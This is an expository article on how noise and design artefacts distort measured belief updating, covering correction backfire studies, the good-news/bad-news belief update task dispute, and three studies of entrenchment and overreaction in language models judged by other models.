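A claim may also have low reliability because people have no settled view of it, not because the rating scale is poor. Many Americans have probably never wondered what Marmite is made from, and may be guessing each time they are asked. It is debatable whether this counts as measurement error, as it is for a model that forms a new belief on every run. Either way, a higher second guess isn't evidence that the correction backfired. The 2020 review suggests asking several questions about the same belief, and asking people how well formed they think it is.

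These results don't rule out that corrections backfired for a few people. A correction that lowers most people's beliefs also prevents many chance increases, so the share of ratings that rise can stay below the control group's even if a few increases are real. In the middle row of the earlier table, 24% of ratings rise without a correction and 8% rise after one. If the correction truly backfired for another 5% of people, about 13% of ratings would rise, which is close to the observed figure and still far below the control group's. The total would be about the same if the correction backfired for nobody but had no effect on three people in ten. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure each person's belief several times before and after the correction.

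### Replications since 2023

Later studies have used larger samples and better measures. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated a 2017 experiment that provided some of the best evidence for familiarity backfires. In the 2017 experiment, people who read a list of vaccine myths and facts held stronger false beliefs a week later than people who read about something else. Sainani and Nuzzo noticed that it ended with exactly 30 people in each of its four groups, although 14 of the original 134 had dropped out, and they doubt this could have happened by chance.

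Ecker and colleagues tested 380 people, compared with 120 in the original study. They measured each outcome with seven questions, because single questions are often unreliable, and also asked one of the seven before the intervention. They added a group that saw only the myths, labelled as myths, which should have made a familiarity backfire especially likely. The list of myths and facts reduced false beliefs. Both immediately and after a week, no group held stronger false beliefs than the control group or than it had held at the start.

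The comparison with the starting point matters because corrections wear off. If belief falls from 6 to 3 after a correction and returns to 5 a week later, it has risen since the correction but is still below where it began. Ecker and colleagues note that many studies cited as evidence of familiarity backfires found only this kind of return. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) surveyed the same people twice around the 2017 British general election and found that a fact-check reduced belief in a false campaign claim in the short term.

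The main remaining evidence for backfires concerns corrections of claims that people have never heard. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, ran three experiments with 1,156 people in total. In one news report, a football club announced that a player's absence was not due to a failed drug test, which the report hadn't previously mentioned. Such corrections didn't backfire when the researchers tested people immediately or after a week. But in the third experiment, which used reports chosen to make readers doubt the correction, a backfire appeared in people's written answers, though not in their ratings.

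A backfire of this kind could be rational. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that a missing player failed a drug test, and expects clubs to deny such a claim 30% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, a denial raises the reader's belief to 11%, because clubs rarely deny things that nobody suspects. So even when noise can't explain an increase in belief, a researcher can't conclude that someone reasoned badly without knowing what the correction implied to that person.

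Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) responds to critics of an earlier analysis by the same team. The critics counted 18 of 52 papers as citing that analysis to suggest that corrections don't work, but the reply counts only six. It maintains that corrections of false claims about science have a real but small effect.

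## The dispute over good news and bad news in human belief updating

Psychologists also disagree about whether people learn more readily from good news than from bad. The dispute is about the belief update task, an experiment in which noise is one of three faults that can make unbiased people look optimistic.

### The belief update task

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people in a brain scanner how likely they were to experience each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, participants saw the base rate, meaning the average probability for someone in similar circumstances. They estimated all 80 risks again in a second session.

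A base rate below the person's first estimate counts as good news, and one above it counts as bad news. In an example from the article, someone who puts their risk of cancer at 40% learns that the base rate is 30% and lowers their estimate to 31%. Someone who starts at 10% learns the same base rate but raises their estimate only to 14%. The update is the distance the estimate moves towards the base rate, here 9 and 4 percentage points. The estimation error is the distance between the first estimate and the base rate, here 10 and 20 points.

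Fifteen of the 19 participants updated more after good news. The slope of update on estimation error was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news. Participants remembered the base rates equally well whether they were good or bad news, and the asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for how familiar, upsetting or common the events were. Sharot and colleagues concluded that selective updating keeps people unrealistically optimistic. In the more optimistic participants, activity in one region of the frontal cortex was less closely related to the size of bad-news errors. Other researchers have since used the task widely, including in studies of depression, where the asymmetry seems to be absent.

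### When nobody learns anything

The first estimate determines whether a trial counts as good or bad news, and it is also one of the two numbers used to calculate the update. This creates the same problem as sorting by a noisy prior. Suppose the base rate of an event is 30% and a person's latent estimate of their own risk is 25%. Each stated estimate is equally likely to be 10 points below the latent estimate, equal to it, or 10 points above it. The person ignores the base rate, so second estimates average 25%.

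| First estimate | Category | Average second estimate | Recorded update towards the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | bad news | 25% | +10 |
| 25% | bad news | 25% | 0 |
| 35% | good news | 25% | +10 |

The average update is 10 points after good news and 5 after bad news. The person has learned nothing, but seems to have learned from both kinds of news, and twice as much from the good news.

The factor of two follows from the errors in the first estimate, which average zero over all trials. The net overestimate in the good-news trials must therefore equal the net underestimate in the bad-news trials. This makes the number of trials times the average spurious update the same in both categories, so the rarer category has the larger average. People who underestimate most of their risks will mostly receive bad news, so noise alone can make them seem to favour good news.

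By this rule, noise would have added about the same amount to both average updates in the experiment by Sharot and colleagues, because the numbers of good-news and bad-news trials were almost identical. Noise could therefore have made people seem to learn more than they did, but it could hardly have produced the difference between the two updates.

Noise affects both slopes similarly because the estimation error includes the error in the first estimate. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, repeated the task with 32 people, whose estimation errors averaged about 20 points. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 points and all quantities were normally distributed, people who learned nothing would have a slope of about 0.16 in both categories. For people who do learn, noise would raise both slopes and narrow the gap between them.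 For example, true slopes of 0.67 and 0.20 would be measured as 0.72 and 0.33.

Uneven noise could still create a gap between the slopes. First estimates in the 2014 experiment averaged 44% on good-news trials and 19% on bad-news trials. Noise has to shrink as estimates approach zero, so the good-news estimates may have been noisier, which would have raised their slope more than the bad-news slope.

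### Comparing your own risk with the average

The best-known criticism of the task comes from Harris, Shah and colleagues, and has little to do with noise. In *Autism, optimism and positive events* (2013), they argued that the method was so flawed that researchers had learned nothing about optimism from it. They developed the argument in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016), which calls the asymmetry a statistical artefact.

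One problem is that the task compares a person's first estimate of their own risk with the base rate for the average person. Suppose someone puts their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, since robbery is rarer than they thought, but the task classifies it as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%.

Shah and colleagues judge updates against a Bayesian benchmark that takes the person's own view of the base rate into account. It uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

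likelihood ratio = odds of own risk / odds of the estimated base rate

rational new odds = odds of the true base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio represents what people know about themselves, such as living in a safe area. For the person worried about robbery, it is 0.111 / 0.667 = 0.167, and the rational new estimate is 6.7%. The task would record this rational fall as an update of −3.3 points, as if the person had rejected bad news. This would happen even if the answers contained no noise.

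To show that unbiased agents could produce the asymmetry, Shah and colleagues simulated 52 agents who followed Bayes' rule and all learned a base rate of 30%. A smaller example with four agents shows how this can happen. All four have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so they consider themselves safer than average. Their estimates of the base rate are too low or too high by equal amounts.

| Estimated base rate | First estimate of own risk | Rational second estimate | Category in the task | Recorded update |
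|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 17.6% | bad news | +12.4 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | bad news | +6.5 |
| 40% | 25.0% | 17.6% | bad news | −7.4 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.6% | good news | +15.7 |

The average update is 15.7 after good news and 3.9 after bad news, although every agent is perfectly rational. Most of the gap comes from the third agent, whose good news was counted as bad. Sorting the trials by the estimated base rate instead gives averages of 11.5 and 9.5. The remaining gap arises because equal changes in the base rate don't produce equal changes in these agents' own risks.

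### The reply on likelihood ratios

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the simulation depends on unrealistic likelihood ratios. With a ratio of 1, Bayesian agents show no asymmetry, and with ratios above 1 they show the opposite asymmetry. Shah and colleagues set 93% of their agents' ratios below 1, with a mean of 0.70. In the data from the 2014 experiment, the mean was 1.12, which was not significantly different from 1.

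However, a mean is a poor summary of ratios. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 differ from 1 by the same factor in opposite directions, but their mean is 1.25. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017) reports a separate experiment in which the mean ratio was about 1.55, yet the ratio was below 1 on 56% of trials. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that people can rate their own risks as lower than average while their mean ratio is 1 or more, and that this happened in their data. A mean near 1 therefore doesn't rule out the artefact, though 93% is far more than Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's 56%.

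Garrett and Sharot's better evidence comes from 2014, when they asked people to estimate the base rate. The asymmetry in updates about personal risk remained when they sorted trials by these estimates. They say that only a small number of trials change category. Sorting this way also helps with noise, because one answer determines the category and a different answer enters the update. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since people gave the two answers moments apart and a passing mood could have affected both.

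The same experiment tested whether people favour good news when they revise their estimates of the base rates themselves. They seemed to, but the effect disappeared when trials were sorted by the estimated base rate and the analysis adjusted for differences between the categories, such as the number of trials. Only the asymmetry in how people updated beliefs about their personal risk remained.

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux went further by choosing the base rates themselves. For each of 80 events, 27 participants estimated the base rate and their own risk. They then saw an invented base rate that was above or below their estimate of it, and immediately revised their estimate of their own risk. Because the researchers assigned events to good or bad news at random, an accidentally high estimate couldn't affect which kind of news a participant received.

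| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimation error | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| Average update | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Update required by the Bayesian benchmark | 11.0 | 12.0 |

People updated too little in both cases, and the shortfall was larger after bad news. This is probably the strongest evidence for a real asymmetry, because the design deals with both noisy sorting and the missing estimates of the base rate. But the asymmetry in updates was only about 1 point (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0). The two kinds of trial also weren't perfectly balanced, since first estimates of personal risk averaged 42% on good-news trials and 38% on bad-news trials.

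### Skewed base rates on a bounded scale

Shah and colleagues also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They included positive events as a check on the task. If people really favour good news, they should readily raise their estimates on learning that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought. Instead, participants looked optimistic about negative events and pessimistic about positive ones, as expected if the task itself favours downward revisions.

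Garrett and Sharot think the choice of events caused this reversal. Suppose every event has a base rate of 30%, and first estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Estimates above the base rate are then 35 points too high on average, and estimates below it are 15 points too low. Someone who always moves halfway to the base rate will lower the high estimates by 17.5 points on average and raise the low ones by 7.5. Learning that an event is less likely than expected is good news if the event is negative and bad news if it is positive, so this person would appear optimistic about robberies and pessimistic about holidays.

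To test the explanation, Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments for each of several lists of base rates. Each simulated participant gave a random first estimate, saw the base rate and moved to a random point between the two. With the skewed lists from two of Shah and colleagues' experiments, all 1,000 simulations produced a significant false asymmetry, which was optimistic for negative events and pessimistic for positive ones. With base rates centred on the middle of the scale, about 5% did, as expected by chance.

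This fault doesn't come from noise. It would remain if people reported their beliefs exactly, and asking them ten times wouldn't help.

The other three experiments used invented base rates, which Marks and Baines (2017) criticise for a similar reason in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*. The experimenters created these rates by adding or subtracting between 17% and 40% of each person's first estimate, so higher first estimates led to larger errors. Across all five experiments, estimation errors for positive events averaged 13.6 points when the news was bad and 7.3 when it was good. For negative events, they averaged 8.3 when the news was bad and 12.1 when it was good. People usually update more when their error is larger, so these differences alone could have caused the reversal.

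Marks and Baines repeated the design with 51 people and half of the events, but changed estimates by a number of percentage points that didn't depend on the first estimate. They found optimistic updating for positive events too. Garrett and Sharot found the same with 142 people and 54 everyday events that might happen in the next month. They used a survey of another 227 people to pick events whose base rates centred on 50%.

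| Type of event | Update after good news | Update after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Negative | 10.7 | 6.6 |

These results suggest that the earlier stimuli produced the reversal. They are weaker evidence that people favour good news, because Garrett and Sharot sorted trials by people's first estimate of their own risk and didn't ask them to estimate the base rate. Noise in the first estimate and the comparison with the average person could therefore both have affected the sorting.

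Sharot and Garrett (2022) point out in *A guideline and cautionary Note* that centring the base rates isn't always enough, because people who tend to give low first estimates still have more room to move up than down. They recommend always adjusting for estimation errors, which removed the false asymmetry in 19 of 20 cases in their 2017 simulations. But those simulations treated each first estimate as the person's exact belief. With real answers, the estimation error contains the same noise as the update, so the adjustment may not work as well.

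### Events that are neither good nor bad

Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested how people update beliefs about neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent. Learning that such an event is less likely than expected is neither good nor bad news, so a wish for a happy future can't explain any asymmetry between upward and downward revisions. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total, they found an apparent bias of the kind that other researchers had attributed to optimism. They also found that the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they couldn't interpret.

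Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disputed the design and analysis of Burton and colleagues' study. The base rates averaged about 30% on a scale from 0% to 100%, which favours downward revisions. Each person had only about seven neutral trials in each direction. The main statistical model also assumed that any asymmetry was equally large in everyone, which overstates the certainty of the result if people differ. Burton and colleagues had used this model because the fuller version failed to produce a stable estimate.

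Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed the data with a fourth experiment of 200 people, which Burton and colleagues had run but left out of their combined results. Only one of four other methods of analysis showed a significant asymmetry across all 500 people. The other three gave p-values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07. Garrett and Sharot count these as failures to find a bias, but results so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 are poor evidence that there was none. Their own argument about skewed base rates also predicts a bias.

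Garrett and Sharot's replication is more informative. They gave 100 people 39 events with base rates between 10% and 70%, and restricted answers to between 3% and 77%, as in the original task. They analysed only the events that each person rated as neutral. Upward and downward updates didn't differ significantly (p = 0.74), and neither did the slopes of update on estimation error (p = 0.67).

The three remaining analyses of the new data did find significant differences. Two compared people with the Bayesian benchmark, and the third estimated a learning rate for each trial.

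| Measure | Downward revisions | Upward revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual update divided by the Bayesian one | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian update minus the actual one | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Garrett and Sharot say that the middle result agrees with Burton and colleagues and that the other two point the opposite way. But by the formulas in their article, a larger value in the middle row means that people moved less than Bayes' rule required, so all three rows suggest that people responded less when an event was less likely than they had thought. Either way, the conclusion depends on the method of analysis, as Burton and colleagues had complained.

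The sorting problem was also larger than Garrett and Sharot's earlier reply implied. In the replication, 25% of the neutral trials would have changed category if sorted by the estimated base rate. Leaving these trials out didn't change the main result (p = 0.31).

A null result for neutral events shows that the original scale doesn't automatically create an asymmetry, but it can't rule out the artefact that Shah and colleagues simulated, which arises when people think they are at lower risk than average. In the 2014 experiment, 84% of participants gave lower estimates for themselves than for the population, but those events were unpleasant. People may not think they are less likely than average to buy detergent, in which case the artefact would affect only the negative events.

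### Where the dispute stands

Burton and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the failed replication. FORRT's *Optimism where there is none*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that replication as the only attempt to repeat their work.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both accept that the task can make people with no preference for good news look biased, and both have used estimates of the base rate to check for misclassified trials. They disagree about whether any asymmetry remains in a well-designed version. The three faults need different remedies:

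| Fault | Caused by noise? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The first estimate decides the category and enters the update | Yes | Assign good and bad news at random, or ask for the first estimate twice |
| The task compares a person's own risk with the average person's | No | Ask for the estimated base rate and sort by it |
| Estimates have more room to move one way than the other | No | Centre the base rates and balance the estimation errors |

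Asking twice works the same way as the split draws described earlier. In the example of the person who learned nothing, the recorded updates would then average zero after both good and bad news. Random assignment also works, but researchers have to show people false statistics, and Kuzmanovic and Rigoux excluded one participant who noticed.

Better designs haven't settled the dispute, partly because the answer also depends on the standard of comparison. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no robust test of optimistic updating existed, and that researchers could only apply several imperfect methods. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's model comparison favoured an optimistic version of Bayesian updating over an unbiased one. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also compares people with a Bayesian standard, but finds pessimism more often than optimism. Many of its participants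 updated largely rationally, and the most common departure was changing beliefs too little, whether the news was good or bad.

Economists can avoid some of these difficulties by assigning people their priors. *Belief updating*, an experiment on good and bad news about money, started participants at probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6. But experimenters can't assign people a belief about their own risk of cancer, so this design can't show whether people protect their hopes about such risks, which the original task was meant to study.

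## What published tests of language models show once noise is considered

Three studies of language models give enough detail to check their slopes against noise. He and colleagues found mostly positive slopes, which they interpreted as entrenchment. Akke and colleagues found negative slopes and interpreted them as overreaction. Jenkins and Cardei also found a negative slope, but warned against treating it as a fact about how models update. Noise can't fully explain any of these results, and how the beliefs and the evidence were obtained matters more than noise does.

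| | Arguing about a question | Choosing experiments | Forecasting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Source of beliefs | Judge model, all steps in one response | Judge model, each step separately | The model's own forecasts, averaged over three answers |
| Evidence | The model's own arguments | Laboratory results | Background written by another model |
| Information about noise | Correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 between judges | Estimate from consecutive moves | 4.1% of the variance of starting values |
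| Slope | Positive in 51 of 54 settings without debate | Negative after correction | −0.582, or −0.564 after correction |

### Positive slopes in spite of noise

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They ran each model with no system prompt, with a system prompt instructing it to doubt its own opinion, and with one instructing it to argue only for its existing belief. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive slopes. The slope averaged +0.037 for forecasting questions and +0.103 for the Reddit questions.

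For decisions about conference papers, the article gives an average slope of 0.086, but its published slopes average +0.057 unless their minus signs are dropped. All three negative slopes come from this subject under the prompt to argue only for existing beliefs, which should have produced the most entrenchment. Across all settings, including debates, this prompt has the lowest average slope, at +0.064, compared with +0.070 for no prompt and +0.066 for the prompt to doubt. The article ranks it highest, apparently by averaging absolute values again.

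Independent errors in the judge's scores push slopes down, so they can't have produced the positive slopes, though they could have made entrenchment look weaker than it was. To check the judge, GPT-4o, the researchers compared its scores with those of three other models and two people. If two judges are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the correlation between their scores equals their reliability. The next table shows two of the average slopes corrected using an assumed reliability of 0.75, which is close to GPT-4o's correlations with the three other models.

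| Correlation between the judge's errors at consecutive steps | Forecasting, observed +0.037 | Reddit questions, observed +0.103 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| 0.5 | +0.22 | +0.30 |
| 0.9 | +0.08 | +0.17 |
| 1 | +0.05 | +0.14 |

The top row can't be right. These slopes are for a single reasoning step, and each problem in the largest comparison of judges had six or seven recorded beliefs. A slope of +0.38 multiplies a belief's distance from 0.5 by 1.38 at every step, so a belief of 0.60 would exceed 1 after five steps. The judge's errors must therefore persist from step to step or be smaller than the correlations suggest.

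GPT-4o scored all the steps of an argument in one response, so a misreading could easily affect every score. If one judge rates every step of an argument higher than another judge does, the correlation between them falls, but the difference cancels when the tester subtracts one belief from the next. Having GPT-4o score the same arguments twice in separate calls would be a better check.

### A judge that has read the ending

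The instructions given to the judge, GPT-4o, are a more serious problem than noise. GPT-4o saw the complete chain of reasoning before scoring any step, and the prompt asked it for its own assessment as an "independent third-party observer". The initial belief is therefore GPT-4o's opinion of the question after reading the conclusion, even when the tested model is DeepSeek R1.

He and colleagues chose a judge because models' own confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, and because users, like the judge, form their impression from the text. But the judge could create a positive slope in at least two ways, even if the tested model's beliefs never became entrenched.

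First, the judge may give more extreme scores to later, more emphatic text. Suppose a model's latent belief stays at 0.60, but the judge's score moves 3.7% further from 0.5 at every step. After five steps the score is 0.62, and the slope per step is +0.037, the average for forecasting. The score would have to drift from 0.60 to 0.66 to reproduce the Reddit average. A model that opens with "there are arguments on both sides" and closes with "in conclusion, this is likely" could easily cause a drift of that size.

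Secondly, knowledge of the conclusion may leak into the earlier scores. Suppose each recorded prior includes a fifth of the update that is about to happen. If latent priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and updates have one of 0.10, then for a rational model:

covariance of update and prior = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0016

variance of recorded priors = 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0404

The slope is +0.04, again close to the forecasting average. Unlike ordinary noise, this error makes a rational model look entrenched, because it raises the prior on the questions where the belief is about to rise.

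He et al. conclude that judge bias is highly unlikely to explain their results, citing the agreement between judges. The agreement doesn't support this, because correlations hardly change when scores stretch away from the middle. The human judges also followed exactly the same procedure as the models, so hindsight could have affected them too. To rule out hindsight, the tester would have to cut each argument off after the step being scored, score it in a separate call and mix the steps of different arguments together.

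On the forecasting questions, the slope varied with the system prompt as expected. It averaged +0.062 with the prompt to argue only for existing beliefs, +0.031 with no prompt and +0.018 with the prompt to doubt. This could reflect real differences in entrenchment, but the first prompt also forbade any hint of the opposing view, which would make the text more one-sided and push a judge towards extreme scores.

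### The link to forecasting accuracy

The main evidence that the Martingale Score measures something harmful is that settings with larger scores had less accurate forecasts. He et al. found this association after adjusting for subject, model, prompt and type of reasoning. For step-by-step reasoning, forecasts from settings with a score near zero were slightly better than always answering 50%, while those from settings with a score of about 0.04 were worse.

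The analysis used the absolute value of the score, which treats entrenchment and overcorrection as the same. This matters most for debates, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative, though none was statistically significant. Noise could also cause more negative slopes to go with lower accuracy, even if the model updates correctly. If a rational model's noise rises from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.10, its slope goes from −0.06 to −0.20 in the earlier worked example, and its Brier score gets worse by 0.0075.

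Taking absolute values also turns imprecision into apparent bias. One debate slope of −0.09 was not significant, so its standard error must have been at least about 0.05. With a standard error of 0.05, estimates of a true slope of zero would average 0.04 in absolute value.

Where slopes are positive, a judge who exaggerates could explain the association with accuracy. If forecasts contain no information, their expected Brier score is 0.25 plus the squared distance from 0.5, so stretching a forecast from 0.60 to 0.66 raises the expected score from 0.26 to about 0.276. Real entrenchment would have the same effect, so the association can't show whether the model's forecasts became more extreme or the judge exaggerated them.

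He and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the association for conference papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy. In one experiment they cite, two committees' decisions on the same papers had a correlation of only 0.58. Even a slope of zero wouldn't guarantee accuracy because, as Kim and colleagues explain, the martingale property ensures that beliefs settle on a final value, but not that this value is true.

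### Negative slopes that survive a correction

In the tests by Akke and colleagues, a model acted as a scientist with a limited budget. In one task it chose a base, a ligand (a molecule that tunes a catalyst), a solvent, a temperature and a concentration for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it picked five combinations and then saw the results. The five models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7.

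A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round. For each component, it divided a total probability of 1 among the available options according to which one the model seemed to think best. It was instructed to estimate the model's belief, not give its own opinion. This produced 673,702 belief estimates from 13,484 pieces of reasoning on six datasets.

After correction with the lagged instrument, the slopes remained negative at every step, and beliefs still moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data and that their results rule out entrenchment. Independent noise is unlikely to explain the negative slopes, because in the simulation described earlier, the estimated amount of noise gave a rational agent a slope of only about −0.04, even without correction.

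Persistent errors are harder to rule out. About 92% of the pieces of reasoning mentioned exploration, and roughly 40% of the models' hypotheses proposed trying something because it was uncertain. If the judge mistakes "worth testing" for "probably best", it will score that option too high for as long as the model keeps testing it. When the testing lasts several rounds and then stops, the error behaves like the persistent noise described earlier and leaves the corrected slope negative. If the model tests something different every round, the bias is in the opposite direction.

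*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), a paper on using model outputs as variables in regressions, warns that using one noisy measure as an instrument for another can fail when the same pretrained model supplies both and the two aren't independent draws. The method's assumption is more defensible when the measures come from different models. Akke and colleagues already had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B score one dataset to check their judge. Using a second judge's score of the current belief as the instrument would remove errors specific to the first judge, even persistent ones. It would also work for the first update, which the lagged instrument can't handle.

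The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and found the same overreaction. This support is weaker than it seems, partly because the inferred belief is mostly a uniform guess when there are many options. For example, if all five experiments in a batch used the same one of twelve ligands, the formula would assign that ligand a belief of only 0.35. Choices can also change without any change in belief, because the prompts forbade repeating a combination and a sensible scientist varies the conditions.

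The judge could also see the chosen experiments, so the two measures aren't independent. But the judge didn't simply copy the choices, since in 35% of batches the model never selected any of the options with the highest judged belief.

### Overconfidence or overreaction

Overconfident priors also make slopes negative, and no instrument corrects for this overconfidence. Akke and colleagues report a calibration error (the average gap between beliefs and observed frequencies) of 0.28 to 0.30, which they describe as clear overconfidence in either the models or the judge.

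The reported calibration error doesn't show that the judge was poorly calibrated, because its beliefs and the outcomes refer to different things. The judge estimated the probability that an option was the single best one, so its beliefs about 20 amino acids add up to 1 and average 0.05. The calibration check counted an option as good if it ranked in the top third. Beliefs that were perfectly calibrated for the best option would therefore be too low by about 0.28 on average. The six datasets have 302 options for 23 components, so the average belief is 0.076 and the mismatch alone guarantees a calibration error of about 0.26. That leaves little of the reported error to explain, and the average gap is toward underconfidence.

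A judge who overstated every belief by the same factor wouldn't create a negative slope, because the priors and updates would stretch equally and a slope of zero would remain zero. Only overconfidence in the models' own priors matters, and the researchers could test for it. They have measured results for nearly every combination in most of the datasets, so they could check how often an option given a belief of 0.6 is the best one.

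Some priors appear to have been badly wrong. For one reaction, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos, a widely cited ligand, in 63% of its selections and the best ligand in only 6%. When the researchers disguised the options as everyday words, with vehicles standing in for ligands, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand 49% of the time and X-Phos 12%. A model that starts with too much confidence in a famous ligand should lower its belief when the data contradict it, and this produces a negative slope without overreaction.

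But the slopes were negative in the disguised version too. The researchers shuffled the labels between runs, so neither knowledge of chemistry nor a bias toward particular words could help the model identify the best option. After the first round, almost all its information about the options came from the results. If its beliefs were still overconfident, it had probably given earlier results too much weight, which is a form of overreaction.

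Overreaction is therefore the most natural explanation for the later rounds of the disguised task, especially since overreaction tends to be harder to detect with the lagged instrument. When the task uses real chemical names, mistaken prior knowledge may explain part of the slope. The claim that the results rule out entrenchment is too strong until someone measures how long the judge's errors last.

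### When noise is small but the slope is still ambiguous

In their forecasting test, Jenkins and Cardei gave models four levels of background, from none to a full briefing. They fitted a line to the probability assigned to the correct answer across the four levels and called its slope the "update slope". "Responsiveness" is a clearer name, because "update slope" could be confused with the slope of update on prior. A responsiveness of 0.05 means the probability assigned to the correct answer rises by about 5 percentage points per level.

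Noise explains very little of the −0.582 slope of the models' total change against their starting values. Each starting value averages three answers to each of 40 questions, so most of the noise cancels out. The remaining 4.1% is consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a single answer, which is similar to the noise in other recent models. These models may therefore be no more consistent than others.

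Even so, the slope isn't evidence of overcorrection, because zero is the wrong benchmark. A rational model expects the probability of the correct answer to rise with good evidence. Suppose a calibrated model gives a claim a probability of 0.75, then sees a signal that is right three times in four:

- If the claim is true, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.75 to an average of 0.80.
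- If the claim is false, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.25 to an average of 0.40.

The lower starting value gains more, so the slope is −0.20, although the model is rational and its answers contain no noise.

More accurate models also have less room to improve, which Jenkins and Cardei describe as a ceiling. With four levels and a forecast that never falls, responsiveness can't exceed 0.4 × (1 − starting forecast). A forecast reaches this limit if it stays at its starting value for the first two levels and is 1 for the last two. The limit is 0.20 for a forecast that starts at 0.5 but only 0.08 for one that starts at 0.8. No model came close to this limit, so the ceiling didn't directly cause the negative slope. But if all models achieve a similar share of their possible improvement, those that start lower will gain more.

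Models with less accurate starting forecasts were more responsive on the Manifold questions and a set about armed conflict, but less responsive on a third set, from ForecastBench. Three of the nine preregistered predictions failed, and all three were about the relationship between starting accuracy and responsiveness.

With only seven models, one model can also determine the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest starting value, 0.577, and the lowest responsiveness. Regressing responsiveness on starting value, using the published averages, gives a slope of −0.23 for all seven models but +0.03 without Haiku. Haiku also failed to give a usable forecast for several questions, mostly those with little or no background, so its starting value may not be comparable with the others.

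### Evidence written by a model that knew the outcome

The −0.582 appears to come from a version of the test in which the model that wrote the background knew how each event had turned out. It was instructed not to reveal the outcome, and a check found explicit hints in only 1.67% of cases. Jenkins and Cardei then repeated the test with backgrounds written by a model that didn't know the outcomes.

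| Average probability of the correct answer | No background | Full briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Writer knew the outcome | 0.521 | 0.687 |
| Writer didn't know | 0.519 | 0.566 |

About 72% of the improvement disappeared. The informed writer may have selected facts that pointed to the right answer, or the other writer may have produced weaker briefings. The results are consistent with both explanations, and under either one, responsiveness depends heavily on who writes the evidence.

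In an ordinary update-on-prior test, evidence written by someone who knows the outcome would raise the slope. Suppose a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim and treats each signal as 75% reliable, but the writer always supplies a correct signal. The model moves to 0.964 when the claim is true and to 0.75 when it is false. Its average posterior is 0.943, a predictable rise of 0.043. With mirror-image questions at 0.1, the slope is +0.11, so a rational model would look entrenched because it underestimated the reliability of its evidence.

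Models that had moved towards the correct answer by the third level had better final Brier scores, one result that held up with both writers. The association became about three times as strong after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the starting forecast. They treat the association as a prediction and not as a measure of skill in updating, since a forecast that has already moved towards the truth tends to stay there.

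### Why two studies disagree in sign

Correcting for noise can't reconcile the positive slopes that He and colleagues found with the negative slopes that Akke and colleagues found. Akke and colleagues already applied a correction, and correcting the slopes from He and colleagues for ordinary noise would make them more positive, which would widen the gap.

Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they have rich prior knowledge and no new data, and overreact when they have little knowledge and weak data. Their experiment indicates that the data matter more than the knowledge, because the models overreacted to a similar extent whether they saw real chemical names, generic labels with chemical properties or disguised options. A model that receives laboratory results can overreact to them, while a model that only continues its own argument may mainly generate more reasons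 for its first answer.

The debates offer some support for this, because each side had to respond to opposing arguments while the method of judging stayed the same. Most forecasting slopes became negative, though none significantly so. But opposing arguments alone don't reliably reverse the sign, since only one of the 18 debate slopes for the Reddit questions was negative, and all 18 for conference papers were positive, with a maximum of +0.25.

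Differences between the judges could also explain the disagreement. In one study, the judge scored a whole argument at once and gave its own opinion, which could create a positive slope through hindsight. In the other, the judge scored each round separately and estimated the tested model's opinion. The studies also have no model in common and measured belief differently. One used the probability of "yes", while the other divided probability among as many as 22 options.

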